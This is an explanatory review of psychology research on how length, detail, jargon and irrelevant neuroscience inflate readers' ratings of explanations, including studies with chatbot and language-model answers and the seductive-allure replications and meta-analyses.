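# Length, detail and technical vocabulary as cues that inflate the judged quality of answers

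## What it means for length, detail or jargon to inflate a judgement

People often have to judge answers they can't check, so they rely on how long, detailed and technical an answer sounds. Psychologists study this by adding length, detail or technical terms to an explanation without improving it, then recording whether readers rate it higher. Some newer experiments use answers from chatbots. Chatbots run on language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words, which can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

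*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), includes a school physics question in which a moving 1.5 kg cart runs into a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. The task is to choose which quantity the two carts then have in common: velocity, kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum. The language model GPT-3.5 gave the right answer, velocity, in several versions, two of which begin with the same definition of velocity. The short one then explains that the carts are stuck together and moving in the same direction. The long one retells the collision, repeats the answer and attributes it to the conservation of momentum. This sounds like physics but doesn't explain the answer, because carts that are stuck together share a velocity anyway. Conservation of momentum only determines what that velocity is.

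For a reader who remembers no physics, the longer version provides no more evidence about whether "velocity" is right than the short one. Both versions give the same answer, so a reader who would put the chance that it is right at 60% after the short version should also put it at 60% after the long one. The participants, who each saw only one version of any question, were nevertheless more confident on average after long explanations than after short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

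These readers used length as a *cue*, a visible feature of an answer that people use to judge a quality they cannot check directly. Detail is another cue, and so is *jargon*, technical terms that specialists use and most lay readers do not know. The three often occur together, as in the long answer about the carts. A cue *inflates* a judgement when it raises the judged quality of an answer without a matching rise in actual quality. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, call ratings inflated when they do not reliably track the quality of the explanation. They add that such ratings need not be irrational, because a reader may take an unknown term as a placeholder for knowledge that some expert really has. Inflation differs from the "seductive details" effect in education, in which interesting but irrelevant digressions in teaching material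 mostly make students learn less, as Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating the seductive details effect by topic and irrelevance signals*.

### When length is fair evidence

Readers have some reason to trust length. *Effects of Feature-Based Explanation and Its Output Modality on User Satisfaction* quotes the persuasion researcher O'Keefe, who described their impression that "longer messages probably have more or better supporting reasons". This is sometimes true. The *cue validity* of length is how well it separates good answers from bad ones in a given setting.

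Suppose that half of all answers from some source are correct, and that 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones are long. Out of 100 answers, 50 are correct, and 30 of those are long; of the 50 incorrect answers, 20 are long. So there are 50 long answers, 30 of them correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{long}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.6$$

A reader who knows nothing else should therefore raise their confidence from 0.5 to 0.6 on seeing a long answer, and lower it to 0.4 on seeing a short one. A reader who jumps to 0.8 gives the cue too much weight. The source's habits justify 0.1 of that 0.3 rise, and the other 0.2 is inflation. Confidence of 0.8 would be fair if 80% of correct answers and only 20% of incorrect ones were long. High confidence can also be justified if the source is usually right. If 80% of its answers were correct, a long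 one would be correct with probability 0.86.

A reader's judgement becomes unreliable when a source changes how it writes but the reader keeps judging its answers in the same way. A language model can easily pad any answer, good or bad.

| What happens to the answers | Correct answers that are long | Incorrect answers that are long | Chance that a long answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
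| Half of the short answers get padding | 80% | 70% | 0.53 |
| Every answer gets padding | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Only the incorrect answers get padding | 60% | 100% | 0.38 |

Once every answer is long, length carries no information and the probability returns to 0.5. A reader who keeps assigning long answers a probability of 0.6, which was well calibrated in the first row, is overconfident in the third. In the last row, length is evidence against an answer, but the reader still counts it in the answer's favor.

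Cue validity in real settings can be much higher than in the first row. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had a language model answer 30 legal tasks of the kind that large American law firms handle, with instructions to work at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level, and asked 51 lawyers to judge the results. In 99.3% of the pairs that lawyers compared, the longer answer came from the higher level. Someone with no legal training who always picked the longer answer would therefore have done better than the lawyers, who picked the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time. This somewhat overstates how well length predicts quality, because "better" here means that the model was told to do better, and those instructions asked for depth and completeness. Still, a lawyer who favoured the longer answer in that set was using good evidence.

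### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Experiments in this field put different questions to their readers, and an effect on one measure need not appear on another.

*Explanatory satisfaction* is a reader's rating of how satisfying an explanation is. Cruz and Lombrozo measured it by asking "How satisfying did you find this explanation" on a scale from 1 to 7. *Comprehensibility* is a reader's rating of how understandable the explanation is. Their question about it, also on a seven-point scale, explained that this included whether readers felt able to tell essential from unimportant information and to connect the statements with one another.

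Jargon can make an explanation more satisfying to readers but less comprehensible. Some of the explanations that Cruz and Lombrozo used were *circular*, meaning that they only restated the thing to be explained. One group of readers got this explanation of why some candy gives off light when crushed: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." Another group got a version of the same length with jargon in place of plain words: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released." Across three topics, swapping in jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.40 points and lowered comprehensibility by 0.48.

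A high comprehensibility rating reflects only how well the reader comprehended the text. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) distinguishes comprehending a message from understanding the process it describes, and a reader may well do the first without the second.

A third kind of judgement is belief that the answer is correct. In some of their later experiments, Cruz and Lombrozo asked how true the explanation was, from "very untrue" to "very true". Steyvers and colleagues asked for the probability that the chatbot's answer was right. Researchers can compare that probability with the share of answers that were right to see how far off readers are. They can call a satisfaction score of 5 too high only by comparing it with the score for another version of the answer.

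People can believe an explanation without finding it satisfying. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* gives the example that the San Francisco Forty-Niners lost the 2020 Super Bowl "because they scored fewer points". In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) also review evidence that how satisfying people find an explanation often has little to do with whether it is accurate. But belief and satisfaction are not independent. In *The Message or the Messenger*, a set of three studies with mock jurors, satisfaction with an expert's explanation was the strongest predictor of verdicts in line with the testimony in the first study and the only significant predictor in the other two. An effect on satisfaction is therefore a reason to suspect an effect on belief, but measuring satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring belief.

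The fourth measure is the *pairwise preference*, a rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same question. This judgement is relative, so the rater picks a winner even when both answers are wrong. People rate chatbot answers in all of these ways, and also by scoring them against a list of criteria, but pairwise preferences are especially important because developers use them to train chatbots.

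### How an experiment isolates a cue

To test whether a cue inflates judgements, researchers make two versions of an explanation that differ only in that cue, assign them to readers at random, and compare the average judgements. The two versions are equally correct, or their logic is equally weak, so correctness and logic cannot explain a difference in the averages. Many experiments also vary quality separately. In the first experiment on irrelevant neuroscience, readers saw good or circular explanations, each with or without the neuroscience, so the researchers could measure how much readers rewarded a better argument and how much they rewarded the irrelevant neuroscience.

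Changing only the cue is hard, because adding jargon to a text also makes it longer. In Cruz and Lombrozo's candy experiment, the plain circular explanations ran to 10–15 words and those with added jargon to 20–22, so they also wrote versions that swapped jargon in and matched the word count. But swapping also removes plain words that meant something to the reader.

Answers that a language model rewrites are even messier to compare. Another short version of the cart answer, which opens with "I am sure", relies on the false claim that collisions conserve velocity, when in fact they conserve momentum. The long version with the same opening rules out kinetic energy and momentum because the carts have different masses, which is correct and useful. Both versions choose "velocity", so comparing them is a fair test of belief in the answer. It would not be a fair test of satisfaction, because a reader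 who knew some physics would have good reason to prefer the long version.

To compare results across experiments with different scales, researchers convert the difference between two averages into an *effect size*. The usual one here is *Hedges' g*, the difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If ratings on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a rise of 0.3 points is a g of 0.2 and a rise of 0.75 points is a g of 0.5. (Strictly, the plain ratio is Cohen's d. For g one multiplies it by a correction for small samples, which *From Evidence to Insight* gives as 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 20 people in each group this takes off about 2%.)

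By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* reports that Cohen, who proposed these labels, acknowledged that the thresholds were arbitrary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.2 means that a random rating of the version with the cue is higher than a random rating of the version without it about 56% of the time, and a g of 0.5 means about 64%. The variances that Cruz and Lombrozo report imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.85 points, so the 0.40-point rise in satisfaction they found is a g of about 0.2.

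The results also depend on whether readers see one version or both, because features that are hard to judge in isolation count for more in a direct comparison. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new; the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, the intact dictionary drew higher offers, because a torn cover is plainly bad but hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot. A second experiment found the same pattern in salary offers to two candidates for a programming job. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that when the candidates were judged together, the one with more experience in an obscure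 programming language was offered $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. When they were judged separately, the offers were $26,800 and $32,700.

Few readers could say whether 115 words is long for a physics explanation, but anyone can see which of two answers is longer. Length is therefore probably easier to judge when comparing two answers than when rating one alone. If so, it should influence pairwise preferences more than single ratings. Comparison also makes real differences easier to see, such as a point that only one answer covers, and a preference alone does not show whether the rater was influenced by length or by a real difference.

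Yang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of length by reversing which answers were longer. They kept the "excellent" legal answers, had the model write new, longer versions of the weaker ones, and brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons that matched ones they had made before. Preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer had helped the excellent answers as much as being shorter now hurt them, and nothing else had changed, length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 percentage points above chance, or about two thirds. The 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from about 44% to 94%. Yang and colleagues do not call the effect a bias, because the longer versions may have contained more useful legal analysis, and rewriting an answer to hit a word count can change its quality in other ways.

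## Irrelevant brain science in explanations of behaviour

The longer legal answers may actually have been better, but experiments on irrelevant neuroscience largely avoid this problem. Researchers take an explanation of human behaviour and add a sentence about the brain that has no bearing on whether the explanation works. Readers without training in neuroscience often rate the explanation higher with the added sentence, which psychologists call the *seductive allure effect*.

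### The original experiments

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They described 18 psychological phenomena and wrote four explanations for each. Two were good, meaning they gave a reason for the phenomenon, and two were circular. One explanation of each kind also contained irrelevant neuroscience. Readers rated how satisfying the explanations were from −3 to +3.

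One of the phenomena is the "curse of knowledge". People read a list of facts, each of which about half the population knew. They said which ones they knew themselves and guessed what percentage of other people would know them. Those who knew a fact guessed too high. Someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might say that 80% of people know it, when the right answer is 50%. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, print the four explanations in full. In slightly different words, they are:

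| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | People find it hard to take another person's point of view, so they wrongly project their own knowledge onto others. | Brain scans show that the curse comes from frontal lobe circuits that play a part in self-knowledge. People find it hard to take another person's point of view, so they wrongly project their own knowledge onto others. |
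| Circular | People make more mistakes when they judge what others know. They are much better at judging what they know themselves. | Brain scans show that the curse comes from frontal lobe circuits that play a part in self-knowledge. People make more mistakes when they judge what others know. They are much better at judging what they know themselves. |

The good explanation identifies a mental process that would produce the error. The circular one only restates the finding that people misjudge what others know, and the sentence about the frontal lobe doesn't supply the missing process. Weisberg and colleagues wrote in their 2018 paper that the neuroscience in these items was irrelevant mainly because it translated information already in the description. Every mental process happens somewhere in the brain, and knowing where this one happens does not explain why people guess too high.

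The first group of readers were 81 novices. Their average ratings were:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanations | 0.86 | 0.90 | +0.04 |
| Circular explanations | −0.73 | 0.16 | +0.89 |
| Gap between good and circular | 1.59 | 0.74 | −0.85 |

Adding irrelevant neuroscience hardly changed novices' ratings of good explanations, but it raised their ratings of circular ones from clearly unsatisfying to slightly satisfying. This cut the advantage of good explanations by more than half. Each novice read explanations that either all included neuroscience or all left it out, so the effect did not depend on comparing the two versions.

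The second group were 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class, who rated all four kinds of explanation. Neuroscience raised their ratings of circular explanations too, and taking the course did not prevent this. The third group, 48 neuroscience experts, did not rate circular explanations higher when they included neuroscience. They rated good explanations lower when it was included, perhaps because they recognised it as irrelevant and counted it as a flaw.

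The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Critiquing a Classic*, called the study one of the most blogged-about psychology papers of 2008, and warned of another kind of allure, that "which confirms what we already thought we knew". The results called for caution because the student group was very small and the versions with neuroscience were also longer. Later experiments addressed the difference in length.

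### Repeating the experiment with text

The first replications also found the effect on novices. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, list an exact replication by another team and successful experiments that used mock news articles instead of the original items. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran five replications with 797 people recruited online, using only the circular explanations. Neuroscience raised average satisfaction in all five, by 0.16 to 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. Pooling these results with the original one gave a rise of 0.40 points (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57), less than half the 0.89 points in the original experiment. Readers' ratings had a standard deviation of about 1, so the pooled rise is an effect size of roughly 0.4.

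Väth and colleagues found a different pattern among students at the University of Göttingen. Team member Julia Fischer had been using the curse of knowledge item in a lecture on good scientific practice since 2008. Each student got a slip of paper with one of the four explanations and rated it from −2 to +2. The in-person sample had reached 887 biology and biochemistry students by 2022. The good explanation's average rating was 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the circular one's was −0.04 without and 0.07 with.

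Adding neuroscience again narrowed the gap between good and circular explanations, from 0.87 to 0.21, but mostly by making the good explanation less satisfying. In this, the students resembled the experts of 2008 more than the novices. Results varied widely between classes, and the preference for the good explanation without neuroscience became clear only after about 400 students had answered. In 2019, for example, 48 students took part, about 12 per version, and an experiment of that size could easily have shown the opposite.

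The classroom results also come from a single item. To test all 18 items, Väth and colleagues ran an online experiment and preregistered it, publicly committing to its design and analysis in advance. They put the neuroscience in a separate sentence so the wording of the explanation itself stayed the same. Each participant rated up to four explanations of different phenomena, one of each kind, from −3 to +3. The team had hoped for 1,000 participants but ran out of time at 584, of whom 430 gave usable ratings.

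These participants ranged from people who had not finished high school to professors of neuroscience, and the effect of neuroscience shrank as expertise rose. The statistical model behind this result estimates how much a feature multiplies the odds that a reader gives a higher rating rather than a lower one. A multiplier of 1 means no effect. Its coefficients imply the following multipliers for adding neuroscience:

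| Participant's expertise | Number of people | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| General university degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

Replacing a circular explanation with a good one also multiplied the odds by 2.0. For someone with only a high school diploma, adding a sentence of irrelevant neuroscience therefore raised the odds about as much as replacing a circular explanation with a good one. The multipliers come from a model in which the effect must change steadily from one education level to the next, so they are a better guide to the trend than to the effect at any single level.

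In the original 2008 experiment, irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of circular explanations but not of good ones. Väth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between its effects on the two. Their experiment may have been too small to detect one, since they had fewer than half of the participants they wanted. But neuroscience may also make any explanation more attractive to lay readers, and the good explanations in the 2008 experiment may for some reason have been an exception.

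Ratings also depended heavily on which phenomenon was being explained. On the model's scale, the difference between good and circular explanations was about 0.7. The standard deviation across the 18 phenomena was 0.55, and the highest-rated was 1.75 above the lowest. An experiment with one or two items may therefore mostly measure how people react to those items.

The curse of knowledge may itself be unusual. Online participants whose education was roughly comparable to the Göttingen students' also preferred its good explanation without neuroscience. They gave it 1.56, against 1.00 with neuroscience, and rated the circular versions −0.33 and −0.40. (The paper assigns these four numbers to the classroom, but it seems to have swapped the labels, because the numbers it assigns to the online participants almost exactly match the classroom averages it reports elsewhere.)

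### How far expertise protects

Experts in both 2008 and 2024 did not rate explanations higher for including irrelevant neuroscience, but they were not necessarily good at spotting circular explanations. In the online experiment of Väth and colleagues, the gap between ratings of good and circular explanations did not grow significantly with expertise, and some researchers with years of academic experience gave circular explanations 2 or 3 points out of 3. Neuroscientists can use their knowledge of the field to recognise that a brain region is irrelevant, but to notice that an explanation repeats the finding they have to follow the argument closely, which they may not do with a short text in an online survey.

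A larger group of experts was better at telling good explanations from circular ones. For *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor recruited 580 people with graduate-level training in philosophy or one of six sciences. These experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and circular ones −0.66. That gap of 2.19 points is about three times the gap among the online participants of Väth and colleagues, whose average ratings were 0.89 and 0.20.

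But this protection did not extend to scientists judging explanations outside their own field, who were still swayed by irrelevant information. General scientific training does not teach a chemist which facts about the brain matter. The 2008 class results suggest that one course in the right subject is not enough either. The Göttingen students, who had no special training in neuroscience, did rate the good explanation lower when it included brain science, but they were tested on only one item, so it is hard to know whether their training or the item explains the result.

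### Pictures of the brain

*Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2007, dated by its first online version) appeared in the same year as the original experiments and reported evidence that pictures of the brain persuade people. McCabe and Castel gave 156 undergraduates three invented news articles of about 300 words each. Each article drew a conclusion that its evidence did not support. One argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because both television and arithmetic activate the temporal lobe. Every student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture, and rated on a four-point scale whether "the scientific reasoning in the article made sense". Articles with a brain image got the highest ratings, while those with a bar graph were rated no higher than those with no picture.

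A second experiment, with 128 students, compared brain images with colourful maps of brain activity that look less like a brain. The brain images again led to higher ratings, which suggested that visual complexity was not the reason. The evidence was thin, however, because the reported difference (t = 1.85) is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07.

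The third experiment used a real BBC article, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", and 108 students. Students who saw the article with a brain image agreed more with the conclusion that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector, but they did not think the headline was a better summary of the results. McCabe and Castel reported effect sizes of 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 for the three experiments and described the effect as "not large".

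The brain images in the first experiment may have justified some of the higher ratings. The bar graph showed only how active the temporal lobe was overall, whereas the brain images showed patches of activity with similar shapes in similar places. The images therefore gave slightly more support to an article that argued from the similarity between two patterns of brain activity. The argument is still bad, because two activities can use the same part of the brain without one improving the other.

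Later researchers mostly failed to find the effect. Michael and colleagues tried to build on it but could not obtain it, so they ran ten replications of the third experiment with 1,971 people. Half of the replications included a passage in which experts criticised the article's claims. Across the ten, agreement ranged from 0.06 points lower to 0.32 points higher when the article included an image. Combining the ten experiments with the original data gave an estimated effect of 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment.

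Michael and colleagues ran their five replications with circular explanations to check whether public scepticism about neuroscience could explain this failure. Adding neuroscience to the text still made the explanations more convincing, which counts against scepticism as the cause. A likelier explanation, which they also offer, is that the BBC article already contained so much neuroscience that a picture of the brain could add little.

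*Look Again* (Hook and Farah, 2013) tested for wider effects of brain images in three experiments with 988 people. In the first, 180 participants read short descriptions of invented research with brain scans, bar charts or ordinary photographs. The type of picture made no significant difference to ratings of the scientific reasoning, but it did affect how interesting and innovative the research seemed. Across all the questions together, participants rated the research most favourably when it came with brain scans. People may therefore like research better with a brain scan and still judge its reasoning the same. Hook and Farah also tested whether brain scans fascinate people who think of the mind as separate from the body. Participants who held this view responded to the images no differently from the others.

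Brain images can still influence readers who have something to compare them with. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, found no effect in four experiments, some of them direct replications. In a fifth, each participant saw material both with a brain image and with another kind of illustration. Those who saw the brain image second rated the material with it about half a standard deviation higher, while those who saw it first rated the two alike. Similarly, in Hsee's study of music dictionaries, the number of entries influenced buyers only when they could compare two dictionaries. Someone reading a single news article can't make such a comparison, and the brain image had no effect under that condition. Baker, Ware and colleagues (2017), in *Making Sense of Research on the Neuroimage Bias*, describe three waves of research: early studies that found a bias, later ones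 that repeatedly did not, and newer ones that find it under certain conditions.

### The average effect and what it hides

By the end of 2022, there were enough experiments on text and images for Bennett and McLaughlin to pool 60 of them, from 28 publications, in a meta-analysis. Their analysis, which Väth and colleagues cite as confirmation of the effect, excluded experts. Adding neuroscience raised lay judgements by an average Hedges' g of 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31), which is small but clearly above zero.

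The experiments' results varied far more than chance would explain. Bennett and McLaughlin therefore also gave a prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new experiment of this kind would probably lie. It runs from −0.22, a small effect in the wrong direction, to 0.72, a fairly large one in the expected direction. Removing eight outliers lowered the average to 0.20 and narrowed the prediction interval to between 0.00 and 0.40.

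Some of the average effect of 0.25 may come from publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results and leave null results unpublished. Small experiments have noisy results, so some should find no effect or even a negative one by chance, but few such experiments have been published. Bennett and McLaughlin also found four unpublished studies, only one of which had a significant effect. They calculated that it would take 5,270 more null results to make the average statistically insignificant. A true average of exactly zero is therefore very unlikely, but far fewer null results could make the average trivial.

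The small experiments may have found large effects partly because of the questions they asked. Of the 11 smallest, 7 asked about satisfaction or quality, and the effect seems to be larger for those questions.

The estimate of 0.25 is probably too low for bad explanations, because the meta-analysis averaged over good and circular explanations where an experiment had both. For the novices of 2008, it averaged a rise of 0.04 points for good explanations with one of 0.89 for circular ones. Experiments that report bad explanations separately, such as the five replications by Michael and colleagues, are a better guide to how much neuroscience helps a bad explanation.

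The size of the effect depended heavily on what readers were asked. In experiments where each reader saw only one version, neuroscience raised ratings of satisfaction, quality or perceived understanding by 0.28, but raised agreement with the material, or ratings of how convincing it was, by only 0.09. Both figures exclude the outliers. This suggests that brain science may make an explanation more satisfying to readers without making them much more inclined to believe it.

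This contrast is less secure than it looks, partly because Bennett and McLaughlin thought of it only after seeing the data. Also, 11 of the 18 experiments on agreement were McCabe and Castel's BBC experiment and its ten replications. All 11 added a picture to the same article, which already discussed the brain, while many experiments on satisfaction added neuroscience to a text that had none. The low figure for agreement could therefore reflect the weak effect of brain images, or the peculiarities of that article, as much as any difference between satisfaction and agreement.

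Better evidence comes from an experiment by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) in which the same readers answered several questions about a mock news article. Irrelevant neuroscience had no effect on how convincing they found the article and modestly raised their ratings of its quality. It raised their sense of having understood the material by 0.94 standard deviations, a large effect, but did not make them better at finding a flaw in the study the article described. Because the article and the neuroscience were the same for every question, differences in the material cannot explain why the neuroscience affected some judgments more than others. If the result is typical, irrelevant brain science mostly inflates how much readers think they have understood.

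Bennett and McLaughlin found no trait other than expertise that consistently predicted who would be swayed by irrelevant neuroscience. Age, general education, enjoyment of hard thinking and scores on reasoning tests were not consistent predictors. Väth and colleagues found a strong trend across levels of expertise, but their scale mixes general education at the bottom with training in neuroscience at the top, so it cannot show which of the two made the difference.

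### Recent failures to replicate

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor argued in 2016 that the preference for explanations with irrelevant neuroscience is one case of a broader preference. In their experiments, readers also liked explanations in other sciences better when they included irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation. They called this the reductive allure effect.

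Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) could not reproduce the effect of irrelevant brain science in three preregistered online experiments, which used materials and procedures similar, and in some cases identical, to the original ones. They concluded that the effect may be weaker than psychologists had thought, and may be changing over time. The same team had already presented three preregistered failures, probably the same experiments, at a conference (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*). They reported there that the result did not depend on whether the topic was politically charged or whether the reader was liberal or conservative.

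An earlier failed replication is less informative. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2016 experiment, from a collection of student projects that Boyce and colleagues published in 2023. In that attempt, irrelevant information from a more basic science had no significant effect (p = .376). But whether the explanation was good or bad also had no significant effect (p = .062), though this effect had been especially strong in the original. An experiment that does not clearly detect the advantage of a good explanation is a poor test of a subtler effect. The replication may have had too few participants, or participants who were not reading closely.

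The three experiments of Wilson and colleagues are harder to dismiss. A single null result is unsurprising when the prediction interval for neuroscience already includes zero, but three in a row with the original kind of material suggest that the effect is now small among people who take part in online studies. It is uncertain whether the effect used to be larger. Bennett and McLaughlin estimated that the effect of neuroscience had shrunk by 0.011 standard deviations a year since 2008, but the trend was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ranges from a slight increase to a fall of half a standard deviation over 15 years. Even a real decline in the estimates would not necessarily mean that readers are now less swayed by irrelevant neuroscience, because the first published estimate of an effect is often too high and later ones tend to be lower.

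## Telling the effect of length apart from brain science and jargon

In the 2008 study, the explanations with neuroscience were also longer and more technical, so readers may just have liked the length or the technical terms. As Neuroskeptic pointed out, the study's design could not show that neuroscience in particular was responsible.

Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) noticed in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* that adding neuroscience to the circular explanation of the curse of knowledge had also changed its sentence structure. In the plain version, the word "because" came right before a restatement of the finding, so the circularity was easy to see. In the neuroscience version, "because" introduced the frontal lobe circuits, and the restatement came in a separate sentence afterwards. Readers could have missed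 the circularity because of this change in grammar, even if the mention of the brain had no effect on them. That would also explain why neuroscience helped only the circular explanations in 2008.

### Crossing length with neuroscience

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins tried to separate these possibilities in the three studies of *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*. For the first study, they took four of the original 18 phenomena and wrote the two kinds of explanation that the 2008 materials lacked. They padded the plain explanations with superfluous words about psychology to match the length of the original neuroscience explanations, and trimmed the neuroscience explanations to the length of the original plain ones.

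The participants were 204 undergraduates and 177 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The paper's abstract gives lower totals for all three studies. Each person read explanations of only one length, either all with neuroscience or all without it. Some of the explanations were good and some were circular. Participants rated how satisfying they were from −3 to +3.

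| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Long against short | 0.34 and 0.12 | 0.22 |
| With neuroscience against without | 0.34 and 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Good against circular | 0.58 and −0.13 | 0.71 |

Length and neuroscience raised ratings independently, so their effects can be added. Going from a short explanation without neuroscience to a long one with it, as in the 2008 experiment, should raise a rating by about 0.45 points. Roughly half of that comes from length. The split is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.04 to 0.42 points for length and from 0.06 to 0.44 for neuroscience. Both effects are small. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so each effect size is a little over 0.1.

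The preference for length was also limited to women, who rated long explanations 0.41 points higher than short ones. Men rated them 0.06 points lower. The researchers checked for gender differences without a hypothesis and had no explanation for this one, so it may be a fluke, but it makes the overall length effect look less dependable.

The four phenomena also gave quite different results. Converting the paper's coefficients into points on the rating scale gives these differences:

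| Phenomenon | Long over short | Neuroscience over none | Good over circular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies' arithmetic | 0.08 | 0.44 | 1.38 |
| Attentional blink (missing something shown just after something else) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Gender differences in spatial reasoning | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Seeing and imagining objects | 0.38 | −0.20 | 0.16 |

Length mattered most for the two phenomena where readers were worst at telling good explanations from circular ones. Readers could hardly have been expected to do better on seeing and imagining, because the good and circular versions differed only in whether a task "uses the same process" or "results in the same array of responses". Four phenomena are far too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if people rely on length when they can't judge the content.

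### Choosing between two explanations

In the second study, 260 people saw a good explanation and a circular one side by side and either chose the more satisfying one or said they were equal. All the explanations were the short versions, so length could not determine their answers.

| Which explanation contained neuroscience | Share of trials on which people chose the good one |
|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% |
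| Both | 72.0% |
| Only the circular one | 51.7% |

With three options, 51.7% is well above the 33% that random answers would produce. Neuroscience lowered the good explanation's share by about 12 percentage points, with most of the drop coming from the undergraduates. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, the difference between the first and third rows was not statistically significant. The figures do not show that neuroscience made the circular explanation the favourite, because the other 48.3% also includes people who called the two equal.

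This result also helps with the worry about grammar. If neuroscience worked by hiding the circularity, people should have found the choice harder when both explanations contained neuroscience, and they did not. Participants seem to have counted the neuroscience in favour of whichever explanation had it. Many said so when the researchers asked for their reasons, and 84% of the answers that mentioned the brain treated it as an advantage, for example because "brain scans and timing seem more accurate". Most of the rest saw the problem. One undergraduate objected that the frontal lobe sentence "just states where the processing is occurring".

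### Plain words and technical words for the brain

The third study tested whether the technical vocabulary caused the higher ratings. One group of 84 people read explanations that mentioned the brain in everyday language, such as "brain scans" and "visual area". Another group of 86 read versions with as many specific terms as the researchers could fit in, such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". The average rating was 0.29 with the technical terms and practically the same without them. Explanations that did not mention the brain averaged −0.03.

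The comparison between plain and technical words is sound because the researchers randomly assigned people to those two groups. The comparison with no neuroscience is weaker because the researchers reused 90 participants from the first study. Unlike people in the third study, those participants did not have to justify their ratings or take an attention check. The third study excluded 50 people who failed that check.

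So a plain mention of the brain seems to be enough, and the names of brain areas add little or nothing. But "parietal lobe" is mild jargon, and a reader who has never heard of it can still tell that it is part of the brain. The study provides little evidence about denser or stranger terms, which other researchers later tested with different results.

### Padding with other sciences

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues left the neuroscience as it was and added a sentence of about the same length, from another field, to the other explanations. They also moved all the added information to the end, where it could not interrupt the argument or hide circular reasoning. In four experiments, 385 students rated explanations of the 18 phenomena on a seven-point scale.

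For a task in which people rotate objects in their minds, none of the three sentences explained the finding. The neuroscience sentence reported activity in the parietal and occipital lobes. The social science sentence reported that a society's level of industrialisation influences how people perceive complex objects, and the "hard" science sentence linked performance to a variant of the ApoE gene.

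The first experiment had no such controls, and adding neuroscience raised ratings by 0.88 points. Adding brain images to the text raised them by only another 0.05. Before the second experiment, the researchers reworded some of the neuroscience to make sure no sentence carried any real explanation, and removed some jargon. Neuroscience then raised ratings by 0.48 points. The rewording may not be the reason for the drop, because the participants were different too, but some of the original sentences may have been more relevant than intended.

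| Comparison | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience over no added sentence | 0.48 | – | – |
| Social science over no added sentence | 0.18 (not significant) | – | – |
| Neuroscience over social science | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Neuroscience over hard science | – | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Hard science over social science | – | 0.20 | −0.07 (not significant) |

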